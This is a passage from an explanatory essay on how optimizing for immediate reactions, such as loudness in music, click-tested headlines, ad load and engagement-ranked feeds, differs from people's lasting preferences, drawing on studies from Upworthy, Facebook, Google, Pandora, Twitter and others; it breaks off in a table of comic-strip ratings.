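People lost weight on both diets, probably because even the ultra-processed one was healthier than what they normally ate. They lost about one percentage point more on the minimally processed diet (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87). The intake figures are less certain, since they come from food diaries that only about two thirds of the participants completed. In a direct comparison, the difference in intake between the diets was 327 kcal a day based on the diaries, but only about 170 based on changes in body composition.

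Here liking may have played a part. Participants' overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly, but they rated the flavours and tastes of the minimally processed food about one point lower. Dicken and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to eat less of it. The withdrawals also suggest that liking mattered, although people found that food more trouble to prepare as well. If dull food makes people eat less, some of the difference between the diets arose because the minimally processed food was less appealing, rather than because the ultra-processed food was irresistible. Cravings for savoury food also fell more on the minimally processed diet, which would be unexpected if people had simply felt deprived of tasty food.

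The two trials together make it doubtful that heightened liking explains most of the overeating. Tinbergen measured his gulls' response by counting pecks. If we count mouthfuls in the same way, ultra-processed food provokes a stronger response than ordinary food, but Hall's trial gives no sign that people enjoy it more. A manufacturer that optimized for the amount people eat could therefore succeed by making food softer and denser, without making it more enjoyable.

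Neither trial lasted long enough to show what happens after a diet stops being novel. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reviews such experiments, which lasted between two days and eight weeks and had roughly 10 to 55 participants each. Both trials also rotated their menus every seven days, which Dicken's team did partly to prevent boredom. Their results therefore apply to a varied diet, and someone who ate the same ready meal every evening might tire of it much sooner.

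## The loudness war in recorded music

The loudness war was a contest among record companies, producers and musicians to make their recordings sound louder than everyone else's. It began with jukebox singles in the 1940s and intensified on compact discs in the 1990s. Listeners could already turn up the volume, so the extra loudness gave them little. Engineers had to reduce the difference between the loud and quiet parts of the music to achieve it, and many of them thought this made the music sound worse.

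### How engineers make a recording louder

A CD stores sound as 44,100 numbers a second for each of its two channels. Each number gives the height of the sound wave at one instant and must be between −32,768 and 32,767. A wave that would exceed this range comes out with flattened peaks, which listeners can hear as distortion. Engineers express levels in decibels (dB) relative to the maximum, which they call 0 dBFS, for "full scale". Lowering a sound by 6 dB roughly halves the height of its wave.

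How loud a song seems depends mostly on its average level, not on its highest peak. The difference between the two is the crest factor:

average level = peak level − crest factor

According to *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026), one release of Nirvana's *Something in the Way* has its highest peak at −0.98 dBFS and an average level of −18.80 dBFS, so its crest factor, the difference between the two, is 17.82 dB. An engineer could turn this recording up by only about 1 dB before the peak reached the maximum of 0 dBFS. Making it louder than that would require reducing the crest factor.

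Engineers reduce the crest factor with a compressor, which turns sound down whenever it rises above a chosen threshold. This is unrelated to the compression that makes computer files smaller. At a ratio of 2:1, a sound 10 dB over the threshold comes out 5 dB over it. A limiter is a compressor with a ratio so high that almost nothing gets past the threshold. With the peaks lowered, the engineer can turn the whole recording up.

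Suppose a drum hit peaks at 0 dBFS and the singing at −12. A limiter with its threshold at −6 lowers the drum hit to −6 and leaves the singing unchanged. Turning everything up by 6 dB brings the drum back to 0 and the singing to −6. The song is now louder, but the drum peaks 6 dB above the singing instead of 12.

Limiting has less effect on the contrast between longer passages, such as a quiet verse and a loud chorus. In an example in Sound on Sound's *'Dynamic Range' & The Loudness War*, a threshold of −6 dB raised the quiet passages by 6 dB and the loud ones by 5 dB, so the difference shrank by only 1 dB. With a threshold of −12 dB, it shrank by 4 dB. People use "dynamic range" for both kinds of contrast, which has caused a lot of confusion about what the loudness war did to music.

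### Why producers chose loudness

The ear is less sensitive to bass and high treble at low volumes, so a song sounds fuller when it is played slightly louder. If the difference in volume is small, listeners may think the recording is better rather than louder. Wendl and Lee (2014), in *The Effect of Dynamic Range Compression on Loudness and Quality Perception*, found that ratings of loudness and quality correlated for rock and jazz but not for electronic music.

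*Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations* (Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde, 2017) describes an experiment by Croghan, Arehart and Kates that tested compression with and without the extra loudness. Twenty-three people compared 13-second clips of rock and classical music with different amounts of compression. When the compressed clips were also louder, people preferred light compression to none. Heavy compression made them like a clip less, whether or not the clips were equally loud.

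As with sips of cola, people making a brief comparison can prefer a version for reasons that matter less later. Someone who plays an album at home can set the volume once. But few people adjust the volume between songs on a jukebox or the radio, so each song benefits from being louder than the one before.

Vickers, in *The Loudness War*, used game theory to analyse the contest, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each record label does better by making its record louder, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Suppose that two labels would each earn 3 points from a record with its dynamics intact. The louder label takes 2 points from the other, and a label that flattens its music loses 1 point. The first number in each cell is label A's result.

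| | B keeps the dynamics | B makes it loud |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the dynamics | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A makes it loud | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the dynamics, A earns 4 points by going loud and 3 by keeping them too. If B goes loud, A earns 2 points by going loud and 1 by keeping the dynamics. B faces the same payoffs, so both go loud and earn 2 points each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept the dynamics.

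After each round, the new level becomes normal and the labels face the same choice again. This continues as long as a label gains more from being a little louder than it loses from the extra flattening. That loss should grow with every step, so the escalation should eventually stop, but at a level that is worse for everyone. The model works even if listeners don't get used to loud music and the labels only believe that loudness sells.

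### From jukeboxes to CDs

Jukebox owners usually set the volume once, so a record cut at a higher level stood out. In the 1950s producers asked for louder singles to catch the attention of the people who chose songs for radio stations. Vinyl limited how loud a record could be. An early pressing of *Led Zeppelin II* was so loud that some needles could not follow the groove, and a quieter version replaced it.

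CDs removed the risk that a loud recording would throw the needle out of the groove. In the 1980s, a typical rock song on CD averaged about −17 dBFS, or 17 decibels below the digital maximum, which left plenty of room for peaks. In 1994, a digital limiter that could look ahead in the recording and turn peaks down before they arrived went into mass production. Many songs on Oasis's *(What's the Story) Morning Glory?*, released the next year, averaged around −8 dBFS.

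*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than 400,000 songs and found that loudness had increased over half a century. Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?* puts the increase at about one decibel every eight years.

Deruty and Tardieu (2014) found in *About Dynamic Processing in Mainstream Music* that production became cleaner and more faithful from 1967 to 1984, then moved the other way until about 2004, as songs got louder and sudden sounds such as drum hits stood out less. But the contrast between soft and loud passages hardly changed. Deruty had suggested in his earlier article for *Sound on Sound* that songwriting compensated for the limiters, because rap and other newer styles often set a sparse verse against a dense chorus.

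Deruty and Pachet (2015), in *The MIR Perspective on the Evolution of Dynamics in Mainstream Music*, extended the measurements to 7,200 well-reviewed tracks, 150 for each year from 1967 to 2014. They estimated that 65% of tracks released after 1994 had more than 3 dB of limiting. Levels varied less among songs from the same year than among songs of the same genre, although artists often tell engineers that their genre needs a loud sound. Genres that lasted for decades became louder along with everything else, so the change is unlikely to have been mainly a matter of style.

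Țînț and Drăgulin (2025), in *From Data to Hits*, measured the 30 biggest American hits from each of four years. They reported loudness in LUFS, a measure of average level adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. A difference of one unit equals 1 dB, and values closer to zero mean louder sound. The peak-to-loudness ratio is similar to the crest factor.

| Year | Average loudness (LUFS) | Peak-to-loudness ratio (dB) |
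|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 |
| 2000 | −9.5 | 10.6 |
| 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 |
| 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 |

(The loudness for 2000 is calculated from the average for all 120 songs, −9.7 LUFS.) The loudest song was a 1990 hit by the duo Nelson, at −4.2 LUFS. Limiters that could make a song that loud weren't on sale until years later, and Țînț and Drăgulin bought their files from Apple Music, so this was probably a remastered version. Other remasters may have raised the 1990 average too, in which case the true increase was larger.

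### Death Magnetic

Metallica's album *Death Magnetic*, released in September 2008, became the best-known example of the loudness war's damage. Its average level was so high that the peaks were clipped and the CD audibly distorted. Its mastering engineer, Ted Jensen, criticized the album's production. The video game *Guitar Hero III* offered the same songs with far less compression, and fans who had already bought the CD sought out copies of the game's version.

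In Sound on Sound, Deruty compared *Death Magnetic* with 4,500 other tracks. The album's crest factors were extremely low, far below those of Metallica's *Master of Puppets* (1986). But some successful albums by Kanye West, 50 Cent and MGMT had similar values without provoking the same outcry. Deruty thought this was because rap has strong beats and sparse passages that provide contrast even after heavy limiting, whereas Metallica's distorted guitars play almost continuously. *Death Magnetic* therefore had little contrast from moment to moment or from passage to passage, a combination he found in only about three other songs, all by MGMT.

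The two versions came close to a controlled comparison, since the performances were the same, but the listeners were not a random sample. People who searched for the game's version had probably read that it was better. The episode is good evidence that extreme limiting can spoil a record for some of its fans, but weaker evidence about ordinary loud records, because *Death Magnetic* was unusual.

The publicity may have influenced other artists. Later that year the mastering engineer Bob Ludwig offered three versions of Guns N' Roses' *Chinese Democracy* to its producers, Axl Rose and Caram Costanzo, and they chose the least compressed one. Their choice surprised Ludwig, who credited it to the backlash from fans and the press.

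### Did listeners dislike the result?

To test whether compression itself makes music worse, researchers have to match the loudness of the versions they compare. Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen (2014) did this with original releases and more compressed remasters in *Perceptual Effects of Dynamic Range Compression in Popular Music Recordings*. They found no evidence that people preferred the originals, and people heard no difference in "depth".

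Campbell and colleagues describe the 22 listeners as music students, who heard 15 pairs of clips twice each and could replay them as often as they liked. The experimenters had deliberately picked remasters with a bad reputation. The students chose the original 54.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They changed their minds about the same pair on 46% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

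A test with 22 people could have missed a small preference for the originals. The remasters may have differed in tone as well as compression, and some students may have already known one version. But if the remasters had been as unpleasant as critics claimed, music students should have been more consistent. Even mastering engineers find the effects of extreme compression hard to hear. In one test, they detected them in an average of 17 out of 24 conditions.

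To avoid differences in tone and familiarity, Campbell and colleagues made 13 versions of a ten-second recording by an unknown pop band. They matched the versions' loudness and had 130 people compare them in pairs. Listeners chose the version with heavy limiting on the whole mix significantly less often than chance. They chose heavy compression at a gentle ratio of 1.8:1, applied to each instrument separately, more often than chance. Campbell and colleagues concluded that people prefer moderate compression to none, but listeners chose neither the moderate versions nor the uncompressed one at a rate significantly different from chance.

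The bad result for heavy limiting may be consistent with the null result for remasters. Campbell and colleagues used the same fast settings throughout and lowered the threshold until a quarter of the recording exceeded it, whereas a professional would adjust the limiter for each song to hide its effects. These tests suggest that extreme or careless limiting bothers people, while the amount on many commercial records makes little difference to listeners in a short comparison at equal loudness.

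Critics also claimed that flattened music is tiring to hear for a whole album. This claim is about R(x, h) as h grows, so clips of 10 to 15 seconds can't test it. The contrast between passages had survived, so Deruty and Tardieu conjectured that such "ear fatigue" might come from the loss of contrast between moments. In a proper test, people would listen to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same albums for weeks, at equal loudness, and then say which they wanted to keep playing.

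The loudness war also raised concerns about hearing damage. Vickers at first assumed that damage depends on the total sound energy reaching the ear, which would make compressed music more dangerous. He began to doubt this after a talk by Susan Rogers, who cited evidence that short, sudden sounds do more harm. A limiter reduces those sounds, so it might protect the ear.

Record companies may have gained little from making records louder, even if listeners lost little. Vickers presented evidence against the belief that louder records sell better, and a 2008 master's thesis by Dave Viney found no significant correlation between loudness and commercial success. That finding doesn't prove that loudness never helped sales, because loudness brings no advantage once every competing record is loud. The labels may also have been wrong from the start to think that loudness attracted buyers.

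The competition for attention may have taken place mostly inside the industry. In 2006 the record executive Angelo Montrone complained in an open letter that mastering engineers were making releases louder to impress industry heads, either under pressure or in anticipation of it. Radio stations apply their own compression, so much of the advantage would have disappeared before a song reached the public. If so, engineers were optimizing for the approval of a client who compared two versions in a studio and did not have to buy the record or listen to it repeatedly.

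### Equalizing the volume

No single label could safely stop competing on loudness, but a radio station or streaming service can remove the advantage of a louder recording by playing everything at the same loudness. This requires a measurement that matches what people hear, such as the one in the International Telecommunication Union's standard BS.1770. A computer filters the recording to reflect the ear's sensitivity, calculates the average energy and reports the result in LUFS. Later versions of the standard leave out silence and very quiet passages, so a long pause does not make a loud song count as quiet.

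In 2010 the European Broadcasting Union based its recommendation R 128 on this measurement and told broadcasters to aim for −23 LUFS. Loud adverts and jumps in volume between channels had long annoyed viewers. The Belgian broadcaster VRT had already tackled the problem with its own scheme, and its complaints about sound fell from about 140 a year to three in 2003.

Streaming services follow the same principle, which they call loudness normalization:

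change in volume = target loudness − measured loudness

Spotify's default target is −14 LUFS, so it turns a song at −8 LUFS down by 6 dB and leaves a song at −14 LUFS unchanged. If both songs peaked at 0 dBFS, the loud one now peaks at −6 dBFS. The two songs now have the same average loudness, but the less compressed one has higher peaks. In the payoff table, normalization removes the 2 points for being louder but keeps the 1-point penalty for flattening, so each label does better by keeping the dynamics, whatever the other does.

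*Loudness War 2026* (Schmahl, 2026) reports that Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and Tidal now all normalize loudness automatically. Normalization doesn't depend on anyone's taste changing or on labels trusting each other, and artists can still use heavy compression if they like the sound.

### Did recordings become more dynamic?

Deruty and Pachet found that loudness had peaked in 2007 and then begun to fall. They projected that between 2017 and 2026 the various measures would return to their levels from before the loudness war. Normalization by streaming services can hardly have caused the decline, since most had not yet adopted it in 2007. The projection was fragile because they fitted a parabola to the few years after the peak, and a parabola falls faster and faster once it starts to fall.

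Țînț and Drăgulin found that the 2020 hits were on average 0.8 dB quieter than the 2010 hits, a drop they attribute to normalization, but had not returned to the old levels. The peak-to-loudness ratio was 9.3 dB in both years. Adding that ratio to the average loudness gives an average peak of about +1.3 dB in 2010 and +0.5 dB in 2020. (Peaks can exceed zero because the wave can rise higher between two stored numbers.) The hits had become quieter because their peaks were lower, and they had not regained any contrast.

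More recent figures suggest that this small retreat did not last. On his podcast The Mastering Show (February 2026), the mastering engineer Ian Shepherd, a longtime campaigner for more dynamic records, put the average mainstream release at −8 LUFS or louder and said that club releases regularly reach −6 or even −4. The music database Mixgraph's *LUFS* page, which covers 110,225 tracks, reports an average level of −10.1 dBFS for the 2020s and −13.5 for records first released before 2000. Loudness rose in each of its four periods. These averages come from different collections of music, and neither source is a controlled study, but both are hard to reconcile with a return to 1980s levels.

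One reason may be that normalization is not universal. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* notes that devices and apps often bypass it or handle it inconsistently, and that users can switch it off. An artist who fears sounding weak without normalization still has a motive to go loud. Pro Tools Expert's *Why the Loudness War Still Isn't Over* describes intense pressure from major labels and artists who believe loud masters are crucial to their success. Clients who compare files in a studio without normalization will also still hear the advantage of a louder master.

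If listeners barely notice typical amounts of limiting, making a track louder also does little harm. In that case, normalization removes the advantage of loudness but gives producers little reason to change their habits.

### Comparison bias or adaptation?

A comparison bias and competition can explain most of the escalation. A song gained from being louder than the songs around it, but the gain disappeared when rivals became louder too. This differs from Martindale's theory, in which audiences tire of a style and need something more exciting. Listeners who had become used to loud music didn't need louder records, because they could turn up the old ones. In R(x, h) terms, the most recent song in h mattered more than the thousands heard in previous years.

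Adaptation may help explain why the sound has lasted. Campbell and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to like compression because so much popular music uses it. They cite a 1950s experiment in which a researcher named Kirk tested 210 college students on recordings with different ranges of pitch. The students liked the full range least, perhaps because they were used to the poor sound of AM radio.

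Kirk then divided the students into two groups. One attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range recordings, while the other listened to recordings with the high and low sounds removed. When he repeated the test, each group's preferences had shifted toward the kind of sound it had been hearing. This is closer to the mere-exposure effect than to habituation, because repetition made the students like a sound more.

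Kirk varied the range of pitch, not the amount of compression, so the experiment supports the idea only indirectly. Other results count against it. Olson found that untrained listeners preferred the full range at live performances, and in Olive's tests even students without listening expertise chose CD quality over MP3 about 65% of the time. If people have learned to like compressed music, though, a new comparison at equal loudness would not show what they would otherwise have preferred. Researchers could find out by repeating Kirk's experiment with two groups who hear the same albums for several weeks, one group with heavy limiting and the other without.

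## Headlines, adverts and feeds tuned for clicks

Record labels made albums louder without knowing whether loudness increased sales, but a website can find out within hours which of two headlines gets more clicks. It runs an A/B test, which shows each headline to a random share of visitors and counts the clicks. These tests cost little and record what people actually do, but most last only days or weeks. Clicks also show only how attractive a link looked before visitors read what was behind it.

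### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, tested different ways of presenting every article it published. Its writers looked for stories and videos that they thought more people would enjoy with better promotion. For each one they prepared several "packages", each with a headline, a picture and sometimes a short description. The site showed each visitor one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and usually published the best-performing package. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined.

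*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. Visitors saw packages 538 million times and clicked 8.2 million times, or about 1.5% of the time. The average package got about 3,570 views and 54 clicks. With so few clicks, if five equally good packages competed, the winner would on average get about 16% more clicks than the typical package by chance alone. The editors did not calculate in advance how many visitors a test needed, and they could stop it whenever they liked, which makes such false winners more likely.

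Pooling thousands of tests averages out this kind of luck, but Matias and colleagues reported in a later correction that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, may not have assigned packages properly at random. The likely cause was a cache (a store of ready-made pages that helps a site handle heavy traffic) that served everyone the same package for a while and then switched to another. The Upworthy Research Archive's website (2024) advises against using tests from the affected period, June 2013 to January 2014, to study cause and effect.

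Every package in a test led to the same article, so in the tests that were sound, any consistent difference in clicks must come from the packaging. *The Language That Drives Engagement* used thousands of the tests to study which features of a headline's wording make people click. Another analysis found that negative wording attracted clicks, and one of its researchers, Claire Robertson, told PsyPost that this effect was present throughout the series.

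This counts against the idea that readers soon stop responding to a successful formula. But negativity is a broad feature, and a specific phrase such as "You'll never guess what happened next" could wear out much sooner, as Martindale thought poets' comparisons did. The tests also ran on Upworthy's own site, so readers who had tired of its style and stopped visiting were no longer in the sample.

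Other publishers copied the style, and in March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Upworthy changed its editorial practices and merged with another company in 2017. Its competitors and Facebook's ranking rules also changed during those years, so it is unclear from the site's history how much readers' boredom contributed.

### What Facebook measured instead of clicks

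Facebook's News Feed ranked posts with many clicks higher, which brought them still more clicks. This rewarded publishers for headlines that withheld information. But according to *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014), when Facebook asked people what they wanted to see, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

In August 2014 the company therefore added two signals to its ranking. The first was how long people stayed away after clicking a link, since a reader who came straight back had probably not found what the headline promised. The second compared clicks with likes, comments and shares, since a story that many people clicked on but few reacted to had probably disappointed readers.

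In 2015, Facebook updated its feed to also count the time people spent reading articles inside it, even if they did not like or comment on them (Fortune, 2016). In April 2016, it began to predict how likely each user was to click on an article and then spend time reading it (CIO, *Facebook's latest News Feed change*). Facebook left out the time an article took to load, so slow loading gave a website no advantage (Fortune, 2016).

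Suppose 10% of users click on a teasing headline and stay for 5 seconds, while 4% click on an informative one and stay for 60 seconds. The teasing headline gets far more clicks, but it averages only 0.5 seconds of reading per person who sees it, compared with 2.4 seconds for the informative one.

In August 2016 Facebook made another change, this time to reduce the visibility of Upworthy-style headlines. This suggests that the earlier signals had not solved the problem, perhaps because publishers had adapted to them.

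Reading time is a better signal than a click because it depends partly on the article. But it still measures a reaction, and publishers can raise it by making an article longer without making it better. Comments have a similar weakness, since people also comment on posts that make them angry. Fortune (2017) later described Facebook as dividing each user into a behavioural self, who clicks and shares, and an aspirational self, who asks for things in surveys but doesn't click on them. Facebook's signals after 2014 were a way to estimate from behaviour what the aspirational self would say. None of them recorded whether someone still enjoyed a kind of story after seeing it for a month.

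### Novelty and primacy in A/B tests

People who run A/B tests have long known that results can change as users get used to something. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), by Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, describes two such patterns. In a novelty effect, interest in a new feature jumps and then fades, so a short test overestimates the feature's value. In a primacy effect, use grows as people adopt the feature, so a short test underestimates its value.

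In one of Microsoft's tests, the news page msn.com replaced a button for the Outlook.com email site with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think that people who expected the website clicked again when the app opened instead, and that some tried the neighbouring button, where clicks rose by 27%. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.

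In this account, nobody liked the new button, even at first. Users clicked more because it was new and confused them. Similarly, a bug in another test gave some users a blank page, and page views shot up because they kept reloading it. A fading response can therefore mean that people are learning how something works, and only another measure, such as a survey, can show whether they ever enjoyed it.

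Plotting the effect against the number of days that people have used a feature can wrongly suggest that a novelty effect is wearing off. People who used msn.com on five days of the test were probably among its most loyal visitors. If loyal visitors always respond less to a change, the curve will fall even though nobody's response has weakened. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare people who differ only in what they have seen before.

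### How Google measured ad blindness

Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang designed such a comparison for adverts on search pages. They presented it in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) and explained the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). They wanted to measure "ads blindness", which is when the adverts people have already seen make them less likely to click on new ones, and its opposite, "ads sightedness".

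The basic design has three stages:

1. Two random groups of users see the same adverts, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees a changed page, for example one with more adverts, while the other sees the ordinary page.
3. Both groups see the same adverts again.

During the second stage, a difference in clicks mixes two things, because the pages differ and the users' experience increasingly differs too. In the third stage the pages are identical, so any remaining difference comes from experience:

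learned change = (click rate of the treated group / click rate of the control group) − 1

Suppose that in the third stage the control group clicks on 2.0% of adverts and the group that used to see more adverts clicks on 1.9%. The learned change is −5%. In R(x, h), x is the same for both groups and only h differs.

The drawback is that the result takes months to arrive. Hohnhold and his colleagues solved this by adding a group that they picked anew each day. Its members saw the changed page only on the day they were picked, and the ordinary page the rest of the time. On any given day, the researchers could therefore compare them with people who had been seeing the changed page for weeks. Both groups saw the same page that day, and season or news affected them equally.

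The researchers followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts in this way. In each case people's willingness to click moved toward a new level and then settled. The curves had roughly this form, where t is the number of days, L is the final change and T sets the speed:

learned change after t days = L × (1 − exp(−t / T))

T was about the same for all ten. If T were 60 days, a one-week test would show only 11% of the final change, and a three-month test would show 78%.

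Seeing or clicking on relevant adverts that led to good pages made people more willing to click on adverts later, and poor adverts made them less willing. Simple habituation doesn't predict this, since repetition alone should weaken the response to good and bad adverts alike. It looks more like people learning whether adverts are worth their attention.

The researchers identified people by cookies, small files that let a site recognize a browser. People delete cookies, so those who stayed in the study for months might have been unusual. The researchers argued that this flaw was unlikely to produce changes that ad quality predicted so well. They found it harder to predict the effects of changes to the page's design.

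Their account of the method gives no percentage for the learned change, only that long-term effects are often much subtler than the immediate ones. A subtle effect can still reverse a business decision, because revenue is a product of several factors:

revenue = visits × adverts per visit × clicks per advert × price per click

Suppose a company shows 20% more adverts and at first earns 20% more. If people then become 10% less likely to click and visit 8% less often, revenue falls to 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.99 times its original level. The company has annoyed its users and earns slightly less than before, though a one-week test would have looked like a success.

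In response to the results, Google changed the auction that decides which adverts appear in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and over two years the company cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50%. Hohnhold and his colleagues reported that this was good for both users and the business. The cut shows how seriously Google took the effect, but it does not measure the effect's size.

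Fewer adverts are not always better. In an experiment described by Stanford's business school, Sahni and Zhang studied a search engine that moved 17% of its most prominent adverts to the side of the page for half of its users. Over two months, those users did not seem more satisfied, and they used the search engine less. The drop took time to appear and then persisted. If the adverts were useful, this fits Google's finding that the quality of adverts matters more than their number.

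### Music, adverts and patience

Adverts that interrupt music offer the listener less. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to the online radio service Pandora, run from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups had three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with one advert per break, two per break, or one and two alternately. A larger control group kept the usual schedule. Everyone stayed in the same group for 21 months.

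Pandora could not fill every advert slot, so the heaviest schedule averaged 5.0 adverts an hour and the lightest 2.7. In the last month of the experiment, people on the heaviest schedule listened 2.9% less than the control group, and people on the lightest listened 1.8% more. Each additional advert per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Whether the adverts came in many short breaks or fewer long ones made little difference.

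The effect took more than a year to develop. At first, a 1% increase in adverts cut listening time by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction had grown to 0.07%. A test of a month or two could therefore have underestimated the harm by a factor of three. About 18% of the final drop came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people who used it on fewer days or stopped altogether.

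The gap between the groups should have narrowed if people had simply got used to the adverts. Goli and colleagues suggest instead that listeners take time to notice a change in the number of adverts, and that the habit of listening weakens gradually. Even so, a listener might find each advert less irritating than the last while slowly ceasing to open the app.

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) used Google's approach but found a different result. Each group of about a million members had a fixed spacing between adverts, while comparison members saw each spacing in only 0.42% of cases. More adverts made members less likely to click on each one, but the learned part of this drop was much smaller than the immediate part. Members' total activity in the feed showed no measurable learned change, although the number of members who took part did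 change, probably because of the less active ones.

The LinkedIn results covered only about three months, and most of the learned effects were still growing. Adverts that people can scroll past are also less intrusive than ones that interrupt the music. No standard correction can turn a one-month result into a long-term one, because even the same treatment of showing more adverts produced learned effects of very different sizes on different services.

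### Engagement and considered preference on Twitter

A longer test shows more about how people behave but still does not measure whether they are glad of it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would do things like reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes.

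A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that this algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about their own side and the other side.

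| What participants rated | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

The effect on anger is the largest. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm's selection would be angrier than one from the recent tweets about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effects on readers' political feelings are small, though they came from only a handful of tweets.

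Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so time spent did not match stated preference for political tweets. Readers of the algorithm's tweets reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Milli and colleagues afterwards built a third feed from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's own views, so asking people what they want may introduce a different bias.

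People might also give answers that make them look better than their habits do. Each participant judged a tweet once, in a survey, so their reactions were considered but could change over time. Someone who asks for calm, informative tweets might find a month of them dull. To find out, researchers would have to let people use each feed for a while and ask them again later.

### The Sora app

In autumn 2025 Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of short AI-made videos. Meta called its feed Vibes, and OpenAI released its Sora app on 30 September with a new video model (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People could make clips by describing them and scroll through clips that others had made. Sora was available only by invitation and on iPhones, yet people downloaded it a million times in five days, according to Sherwood News.

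Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly download figures from the market-research company Appfigures. Downloads rose from 2.5 million in October to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The November peak was partly due to the launch of an Android version that month. On iPhones alone, Sherwood reported a steady fall, from nearly 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. The exact timing of the decline is uncertain because Sherwood's December total for both systems, also based on Appfigures data, is closer to 3.2 million than 2.2 million.

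AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. OpenAI shut the service on 26 April. Disney's planned deal to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion also ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Falling downloads don't by themselves show that the novelty wore off, because downloads count only new users. Someone who installs an app in October and watches it every evening until March appears in the figures once. Suppose 10 million people would ever want the app, 30% of those who don't yet have it install it each month, and nobody ever tires of it. Downloads would then be 3.0 million in the first month, 2.1 million in the second and 1.5 million in the third, which is not far from Neowin's figures for November to January.

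Other signs reflect use more directly. Consumer spending in the app fell by 32% in January, and Sherwood noted that some popular accounts stopped reposting Sora videos elsewhere after a few weeks. But spending depends on how many new users arrive, and these accounts may not be typical.

The closure is no better as evidence, because the app was expensive to run. Each clip took minutes to generate, and Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, also attributes the closure to the computing power the app used. A popular feed could have been closed for the same reason, though fading interest might have made the cost harder to justify. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI was considering bringing the app back.

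To measure novelty decay, OpenAI would need to follow people who joined in the same week and record how many still watched, and for how long, after one, four and twelve weeks. This wouldn't show the cause of any decline. The feed shows a new clip each time, so people might be tiring of AI videos as a style, of that month's jokes or of having to make their own videos. Giving some users a feed that mixed AI clips with ordinary ones would help separate these causes. If they stayed longer than users who saw only AI clips of similar quality, tiring of the style would be a likely reason for the decline.

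## Comic strips and bandit algorithms for preferences that wear out

Music services and video feeds repeatedly choose what to offer a person next. Many of the algorithms designed for such choices assume that the person's liking for each option stays the same. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* using comic strips, which take only seconds to read and which few people have strong feelings about beforehand.

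### Fifty comics in two orders

The researchers took ten strips from each of five series: a family comic, an office comic, a series of gags, and political cartoons by a conservative and a liberal artist. Online workers read all 50 in less than half an hour and rated their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. Forty people saw the series in rotation, so every fifth strip came from the same one. Another 38 saw ten strips from one series, then ten from the next, and so on. Both groups saw the strips within each series in the same order.

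If people's liking for a series were fixed, both groups should have given it about the same average rating. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in rotation than in blocks. Heavy readers are those who read comics daily.

| Series | Everyone | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gags | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Conservative cartoons | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
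| Office | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |
| Liberal cartoons | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |

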